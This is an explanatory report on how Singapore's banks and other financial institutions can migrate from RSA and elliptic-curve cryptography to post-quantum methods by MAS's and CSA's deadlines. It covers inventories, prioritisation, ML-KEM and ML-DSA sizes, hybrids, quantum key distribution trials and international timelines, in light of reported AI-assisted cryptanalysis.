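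Cryptographers also call a system "broken" when someone finds an attack clearly faster than the best one known before, even if the attack is impractical. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new method needed only 2¹⁰⁰, a million computers, each performing a trillion steps a second, would still take about 40,000 years. If it needed 2⁸⁰, the same computers would finish in two weeks. Both would count as breaks, and outsiders don't know which is closer to the actual number of steps.

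Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the migration of their systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They know the details, and such a rushed migration is expensive, so the decision suggests that they take the risk of better attacks seriously, though it doesn't show that a practical one exists. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported the view on 3 December that there was no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption. There is still no public evidence of a practical break, but the weaknesses are now confirmed.

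In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The result is less alarming than it sounds because the gain came from faster engineering of a known method, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is still about 35 billion times harder to factor.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main quantum-resistant replacements. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the NSA's warning to these papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the papers. A group of cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack on the current lattice standards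 needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. They expect the attack to improve but recommend continuing the migration, since a quantum computer could use far fewer resources to break the methods being replaced.

None of these disclosures reduces the published number of qubits needed to break RSA or elliptic curves. AI may lower that number later, because researchers already use it to look for more efficient error correction. More importantly, the third period in Mosca's rule should now be the time until any practical attack, quantum or not. For elliptic curves, this time could be shorter than the range Chia gave in July, and a bank would be unwise to plan on the full ten years.

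British regulators urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weaknesses in cryptography but left the existing migration deadlines unchanged, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). Soghoian worries more about panic, because replacing encryption in a hurry can take down the systems it is supposed to protect. For a bank, that danger is more certain than an attack whose resource requirements only a small group knows.

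## Replacing vulnerable encryption by the end of the decade

A bank can start replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography now, because post-quantum methods have final standards and run on ordinary computers. Finishing by the end of 2030, as MAS wants, will be much harder, because a bank can switch off an old method only when its suppliers, its customers and other banks no longer need it. Several countries have allowed until 2035 to complete the replacement.

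### From advice to timelines

On 20 February 2024 MAS sent the chief executives of all financial institutions a circular on quantum risk, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes advisory on addressing cybersecurity risks associated with quantum* (2024). The circular's measures were suggestions that supplemented MAS's existing notices and guidelines, as Linklaters' *Managing Cybersecurity Risks Associated with Quantum* explains. MAS suggested that institutions list the cryptography they use, decide what to replace first and ask suppliers about their plans. It also wanted them to develop crypto-agility, the ability to change cryptographic methods without rebuilding the systems that use them. Finextra's *Singapore warns banks to prepare for quantum computing cyber threat* treated crypto-agility as central to the advice.

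Over the next 18 months, MAS ran two trials of quantum-resistant technology and, as FF News reported, opened a quantum track in one of its grant schemes. In July 2026 Chia promised supervisory expectations with timelines, and in November MAS began consulting on them.

The proposed circular covers financial institutions in Singapore and includes what MAS calls "indicative milestones and completion timelines". The word "indicative" suggests supervisors will allow some flexibility. MAS may change the proposals before it issues the circular, and it does not appear to have published any responses by early December.

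A circular has no legal effect of its own, but MAS's proposed technology-risk notices may make the cryptographic inventory compulsory. If MAS adopts them unchanged, an institution that never lists its cryptography would commit an offence. Replacing vulnerable encryption would remain only a supervisory expectation.

Marin Ivezic (2026), in *MAS Targets Quantum Resilience for FIs by End of Decade*, welcomed the use of several milestones. He argued that with only a final date, institutions could put the work off until 2029 and then fail. He also thinks boards more readily pay to meet obligations than to guard against threats. Both points are plausible, though Ivezic is a consultant who sells advice on quantum migration, so he has a commercial interest in banks starting early.

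### Finding every use of cryptography

A large bank uses cryptography in thousands of places, many of them inside products it bought. A cryptographic inventory records where each use is, which method it relies on and what it protects. An entry for the mobile app might record that:

- the app connects with an elliptic-curve key exchange and an RSA certificate
- the connection carries balances and identity documents, which must stay secret for 20 years
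- a supplier's device in front of the bank's servers handles the encryption
- the mobile team is responsible, and the supplier's contract ends in 2028.

The contract date matters because renewal is the bank's best chance to demand a new method.

Staff can find many uses of cryptography by recording which methods appear in network traffic, but this misses systems that seldom connect. Searching source code finds cryptography in the bank's own programs. For software it bought, the bank has to ask the supplier, who may take months to answer. Staff also need to check hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that hold a bank's most important keys, because some models can't run the new methods even after an update.

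Listing everything before replacing anything could use up most of the time left before 2030. In its July 2026 migration handbook, CSA advised organisations to search their "crown jewels", the systems that matter most, before the rest, according to Ivezic's *Singapore Tells Its Critical Infrastructure to Finish Quantum-Safe Migration by 2031* (2026). CSA's companion questionnaire, the Quantum Readiness Index, lets an organisation rate itself on ten objectives, from "not started" to continuous improvement. A bank can test its inventory more directly by recording a week of traffic from one important system and looking for any method or supplier that the inventory lacks.

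### Ranking three systems

Mosca's rule, which adds the secrecy period to the migration time, also gives the latest safe date to start work on each system:

*latest start = year the encryption fails − years needed to change the system − years the data must stay secret*

For three hypothetical systems, the rule gives one set of dates if an attacker can break the old encryption methods in 2033 and another if that happens in 2029.

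| System | Secrecy needed | Time to change | Latest start, failure in 2033 | Latest start, failure in 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backups sent to a cloud provider | 25 years | 1 year | 2007 | 2003 |
| Signed payment instructions between banks | None | 4 years | 2029 | 2025 |
| Bookings for branch appointments | 1 year | 1 year | 2031 | 2027 |

The backups should come first. They are already too late by either date, and every night the bank sends more records it can never get back. The change is also fairly easy, because the bank needs agreement from only one supplier.

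The payment instructions come second, but the bank should start on them at the same time. They don't need to be secret, but once someone can forge a signature, each forgery could move money. The work takes four years, mostly because many banks have to agree on a format and test it. A bank that waited until 2029 to start would finish in 2033, three years after MAS's target.

The appointment system can wait for its next ordinary upgrade. An attacker who reads last year's bookings gains little, and upgrading it sooner would take money and staff time that the other two systems need.

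Exposure can change this order. If the backups travel over a private cable between two buildings that the bank controls, they are much harder for an outsider to copy than if they cross the public internet. The bank might then assign its best engineers to the payment system first. The ranking should also allow for uncertainty about when the encryption will fail, especially for the payment system, which has three years to spare if that happens in 2033 but is already a year late if it happens in 2029.

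### The three new standards

In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, methods that run on ordinary computers and resist quantum attack. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures.

When a banking app uses ML-KEM to connect to a bank, it sends the bank a new public key. The bank encrypts a random value with that key and sends the result back. Only the app can decrypt it, and both sides then use the value to make their shared AES key.

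ML-KEM relies on equations with small errors in them. Anyone can solve x + 2y = 8 and 3x + y = 9 to find that x is 2 and y is 3. If someone secretly changes the totals to 9 and 8, the usual method gives the wrong answer, 1.4 and 3.8. With two unknowns, an attacker could try every small error. The common version, ML-KEM-768, hides 768 secret numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3,329, so a guess that is almost right looks no different from one that is far off. Nobody has published a practical way to find the numbers, with or without a quantum computer.

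ML-DSA rests on related mathematics, while SLH-DSA uses only one-way hash functions. SLH-DSA is therefore a useful reserve if someone finds a serious weakness in the lattice mathematics behind the other two, a possibility that Anthropic's November papers made less remote. However, its signatures are much larger and slower to produce.

| Method | Purpose | Public key | Signature, or reply in a key exchange |
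| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elliptic curve (X25519), old | Key exchange | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key exchange | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| Elliptic curve (P-256), old | Signature | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| RSA-2048, old | Signature | About 256 bytes | 256 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signature | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signature | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

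CSA recommends all three standards and AES with 256-bit keys, and wants organisations to stop using RSA and elliptic curves at every key size. Ivezic objects that a hurried reader of the handbook could conclude that 128-bit AES must also be replaced by 2031. I agree that replacing it would be a poor use of the time before then, since quantum computers threaten AES far less than the public-key methods.

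### What the larger sizes do to payments and cards

A clearing system that handles 2 million signed messages a day would carry about 4.8 gigabytes of ML-DSA-44 signatures, compared with 128 megabytes of elliptic-curve ones. A modern network can handle that easily, but the message format is more likely to cause trouble. If it reserves 256 bytes for a signature, an ML-DSA-44 signature won't fit, and every bank that uses the format will have to change it.

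Older network equipment can also fail. A standard internet packet holds about 1,500 bytes. The first message of a web connection used to fit in one packet, but with an ML-KEM key it usually needs two. When browser makers switched on the new method in 2024, some servers and firewalls couldn't process the split message and dropped the connection. A bank should therefore test the whole route to its servers, including any equipment that belongs to a customer's employer.

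Payment cards have much less room. Most card payments go to the bank for approval, and the bank verifies the card using a secret key they share. Quantum computers pose little threat to that check. Some terminals, such as transit gates, can't wait for the bank, so they check a chain of signatures instead. The payment network signs the bank's public key, the bank signs the card's public key, and the card signs the transaction. The card has to send both public keys and all three signatures to the terminal.

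| Signature method | Data the card sends | Time at the basic contactless speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elliptic curve (P-256) | 320 bytes | 0.02 seconds |
| ML-DSA-44 | 9,884 bytes | 0.75 seconds |

The card industry aims to finish a tap in about half a second, so ML-DSA-44 would miss the target before the chip had done any calculation. Some cards can transmit faster, and engineers may find a more compact design. A bank could also give up offline checks, but its customers would then depend more on the network.

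Cards take years to replace, too. A five-year card issued in 2027 will still work in 2032. If it relies on RSA for offline checks, the bank must replace it early, limit what it can do, or miss the end-of-decade aim for that card.

### Combining old and new methods

RSA has survived almost 50 years of attempts to break it, while experts have studied the new methods for much less time. Many organisations therefore use a hybrid of old and new methods. In a hybrid key exchange, the app and the bank agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix them to make the final key. An attacker needs both secrets to work out that key. The elliptic-curve part adds only 32 bytes in each direction, so the extra protection adds little overhead for most connections.

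The AI discoveries of December 2026 weaken this case a little. If elliptic curves are among the affected methods, as several specialists suspect, the old half of a hybrid may give less protection than its designers expected. The hybrid would still be at least as strong as ML-KEM alone, so a bank that already uses one has no reason to rush to replace it.

Hybrid signatures are a harder choice. Every receiver has to check two signatures, the formats are still under development, and the bank must later make another round of changes to remove the older algorithm. Hybrids may also conflict with CSA's goal of having vulnerable cryptography out of use in critical infrastructure by the end of 2031. Read strictly, that goal would rule out a hybrid that uses elliptic-curve cryptography. CSA is still preparing detailed guidance and could settle the point there.

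Crypto-agility prepares a bank to replace the new methods too, if it ever has to. In a poorly designed system, programmers have written the name of the method and the length of its keys into hundreds of programs. In an agile one, those programs call a central service to sign messages, so engineers can change the method in one place. The bank can test this by moving a copy of one important system from ML-DSA to SLH-DSA, which shouldn't require the team to rewrite the application.

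### The two trials

In November 2024 MAS and the Banque de France, the French central bank, completed a test of post-quantum email between Singapore and Paris. They signed messages with CRYSTALS-Dilithium and encrypted them with CRYSTALS-Kyber, the designs that became ML-DSA and ML-KEM. The messages travelled over the ordinary internet, so the test showed that two institutions on different continents can use the new methods without a special network. It is weak evidence about payments, however, because an extra second or a few more kilobytes per message matters little for email but might noticeably slow a payment system that handles thousands of messages a second.

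The other trial examined quantum key distribution, which uses single particles of light to share a key. The sender encodes a 0 or a 1 in each particle, using one of two encodings chosen at random. The receiver also picks an encoding at random for each particle, and afterwards the two sides keep only the bits for which their choices matched.

An eavesdropper has to guess how each particle is encoded and will be wrong half the time. A wrong guess disturbs the particle, and the receiver then gets the wrong bit half the time. Intercepting every particle therefore corrupts about a quarter of the bits that the two sides keep. If they compare 100 of those bits, their chance of seeing no error is about 1 in 3 trillion.

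MAS agreed in August 2024 to try quantum key distribution with DBS, HSBC, OCBC and UOB, using equipment from the network company SPTel and the start-up SpeQtral. FF News reported that the partners wanted to find out whether the technology was viable, effective and applicable in financial services. They published a technical report on 29 September 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Industry Partners Publish Technical Report* (2025). MAS and the banks got the equipment working and used it to test the secure transmission of sensitive data, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Report Provides Insights on Benefits and Limitations of Quantum Key Distribution*. The trial showed that the technology can work between a few large institutions, but it couldn't show that banks need it, because post-quantum cryptography can protect the same links.

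CSA treats post-quantum cryptography as the main route and key distribution as an extra control for a few high-security links between fixed points. Ivezic lists its reasons:

- Key distribution produces no digital signatures, so it can't show who authorised a payment.
- The two ends need another way to prove their identity. Without one, an attacker can sit in the middle and share a separate key with each side.
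- Over long distances the key passes through relay stations, and an intruder at any of them could read it.
- Flaws in the physical equipment can leak information, and international bodies are still writing the standards for testing it.

Quantum key distribution also needs special hardware at both ends, so it can't protect a customer's phone on a mobile network, whereas an app update can add ML-KEM. CSA's judgement is more convincing because Singapore had reasons to favour key distribution. The government had backed a national quantum-safe network, and CSA consulted SpeQtral on its readiness index.

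Security agencies elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. The NSA does not recommend quantum key distribution for US national security systems, and the UK's NCSC does not endorse it for government or military use. In 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies jointly advised that it suits only niche uses for now and that post-quantum cryptography should take priority.

### Testing, changing over and switching off

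A bank can choose a signature method on its own, but the banks it deals with must also support that method. If it signs a payment with ML-DSA and the receiving bank's software expects RSA, the receiver will reject a genuine payment. The bank should test first with invented transactions, then with a few real ones of low value. The tests should include at least one counterparty that uses a different supplier, because two copies of the same product may share a mistake that doesn't show up when they are tested against each other.

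For signatures, the banks have to move in a fixed order, and they get no protection until the end.

| Step | What the banks do | Can a forged old signature still work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept both | Every receiver learns to check the new signatures | Yes |
| Send the new one | Every sender switches to the new method | Yes, because receivers still accept the old one |
| Refuse the old one | Every receiver rejects messages that have only an old signature | No |

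One slow bank can delay the last step for everyone. The payment system's operator therefore needs to set a date after which it will refuse old signatures, and to know well beforehand which members will miss it. ABS or the operators of Singapore's payment systems could coordinate this, since they already deal with all the banks.

A bank gains much more by moving early on encryption than on signatures. Once the bank and its cloud provider use ML-KEM on a link, a future quantum computer should be unable to decrypt traffic recorded from then on, even if other banks are years behind. This is a good reason to upgrade encryption on sensitive links first and signatures later.

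Banks often keep the old encryption method available in case the new one fails. This is sensible for a few weeks, but it lets an attacker tamper with the start of a connection so that each side appears to the other to support only the old method. Well-designed protocols detect this, but only while the signatures that protect this initial exchange are secure. Banks should set an end date for the fallback when they introduce it.

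Replacing vulnerable encryption also involves old data. If a bank protected an archive's AES key with RSA, it should protect that key again with ML-KEM and destroy the old copies. Long-term contracts need a new signature or a trusted timestamp while the original signature is still reliable.

The bank has finished replacing vulnerable encryption when its systems refuse a test connection that offers only an old encryption method, a month of traffic shows none of these methods in use, and each remaining exception has an owner and an end date.

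### How Singapore's dates compare with others

Banks that run critical information infrastructure have to plan for CSA's dates as well as MAS's. CSA expects owners of this infrastructure to submit a migration plan by 31 March 2027. From 1 January 2028, new systems should support quantum-safe methods or be ready for them. Owners should finish migrating by 31 December 2031.

The legal status of these dates is unclear. CSA calls them "requirements", but the handbook's disclaimer says the handbook is not mandatory, and the 2028 and 2031 milestones are worded with "should". CSA can bind owners through a code of practice or a written direction, but as of early August Ivezic had found no published instrument containing the dates.

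CSA encourages other organisations with a significant quantum risk to have a plan by the end of 2027 and complete it by 2035, Siak reported. A small insurer that runs no critical infrastructure could cite the 2035 date, although MAS's aim for financial institutions is 2030. The MAS circular would be the natural place to clarify whether small institutions get longer.

The UK dates in the next table come from National Technology News' *NCSC sets out timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, and the Hong Kong target comes from Ye (2026), *Hong Kong banks just starting to prepare for quantum threats*. Ivezic collected the G7, Swiss, EU and US dates.

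| Authority | Who or what it covers | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAS | Financial institutions in Singapore | Quantum resilience before the end of the decade |
| CSA | Critical information infrastructure | Plan by March 2027; new systems ready from 2028; finish by end of 2031 |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Critical financial systems | Migration in 2030 to 2032 |
| Switzerland (FINMA, the financial regulator) | Financial institutions | Roadmaps by mid-2027 |
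| Hong Kong (HKMA) | Banks | Full preparedness by 2030 |
| EU | Organisations in member states | First steps by end of 2026; high-risk uses by 2030; the rest by 2035 |
| UK (NCSC) | Organisations in general | Inventory and plan by 2028; high-priority upgrades by 2031; finish by 2035 |
| US | Most important federal systems | Key exchange by end of 2030; signatures by end of 2031 |
| US | Remaining federal systems | 2035 |

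MAS's target is among the earliest, but authorities may mean different things by their dates. Chia did not define "quantum resilience" in his speech. If it means that banks have replaced every old method, MAS's target is roughly five years earlier than those of the EU and the UK. If it means that important systems are safe and banks have the rest under control, the target is close to those of the EU, the G7 and the US. The second reading seems more realistic to me. The US order of June 2026 gives signatures a year longer than key exchange, which fits the greater urgency of protecting data that attackers can record now and decrypt later.

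Institutions have made little progress towards any of these dates. FINMA surveyed 60 Swiss financial institutions between November 2025 and January 2026. According to Ivezic, 72% had no quantum-safe measures planned or under way, though two-thirds expected quantum computing to affect them directly within seven years, so at least 23 institutions must have expected to be affected but had no plan. Ye reported that Hong Kong's banks scored 2.3 out of 10 in the first results of HKMA's readiness index in July 2026.

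Neither figure covers Singapore, where MAS had been advising institutions since 2024. MAS could run a similar survey and publish the total. Without a baseline, outsiders will not be able to tell in 2028 whether MAS's timelines have made any difference.

### Whether early migration is worth the cost

A bank that moves early may pay for immature products and then have to replace them. The internet standards for using ML-DSA and ML-KEM in certificates and secure messages appeared only in October 2025 and March 2026. Support in hardware security modules is uneven, according to Ivezic, and a laboratory may have tested a product's ML-KEM calculation without certifying the whole device. CSA advised against large-scale migration until some of the standards were final, although those standards were further along than its handbook indicated.

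In August, CSA and GovTech used CSA's *Quantum-Safe Market Readiness and Capability* (2026) to ask companies which quantum-safe products and services they could offer the government. Six weeks earlier, CSA had published a date from which critical infrastructure owners should buy them.

The cost of migration is also unknown, and CSA's handbook gives no estimate, even as a rough share of a security budget. *Quantum-Safe Migration Pilots* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a new CSA grant pays up to 70% of the cost of a pilot, with priority for critical infrastructure owners. An owner would pay as little as S$150,000 for a S$500,000 pilot. But a pilot is a small part of a migration, and a bank's largest expense may be replacing devices that otherwise work well.

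That expense depends heavily on when a bank starts buying devices that support the new methods. For example, a bank with 1,000 encryption devices that each last seven years replaces about 143 a year. If every replacement from 2027 supports the new methods, the bank will have renewed 571 devices by the end of 2030 and must replace the other 429 early. If it starts a year later, it must replace 571 early. At S$20,000 a device, the delay adds nearly S$3 million in early replacements. CSA's 2028 procurement rule prevents some of this waste, but a careful buyer would apply it sooner.

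Waiting might still make sense if a quantum computer that can break encryption is far off. A 2025 Global Risk Institute survey of 26 experts, cited by Ivezic, put the chance of such a computer within ten years at 28 to 49%. At those odds, a bank that delays replacing its digital signatures will probably avoid harm, but it has a strong reason to act on data that must stay secret for 25 years. The survey predates the AI discoveries of late 2026.

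The objection is therefore strongest against replacing everything at once. A bank gains, and risks little, by completing its inventory, writing the new methods into contracts and protecting its most sensitive links now. It has better reason to wait for certified hardware before changing the keys at the centre of its payment systems, and for a workable design before changing its cards. In the meantime, it should ask suppliers for a delivery date and a working test version, since any supplier can call its product "quantum-ready".

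Some systems will probably miss 2030. Ivezic expects some critical infrastructure operators to miss even CSA's 2031 date, and he would accept 80% migration with documented exceptions for the rest. MAS could reasonably take the same view, provided the exceptions are the appointment systems and not the backups.
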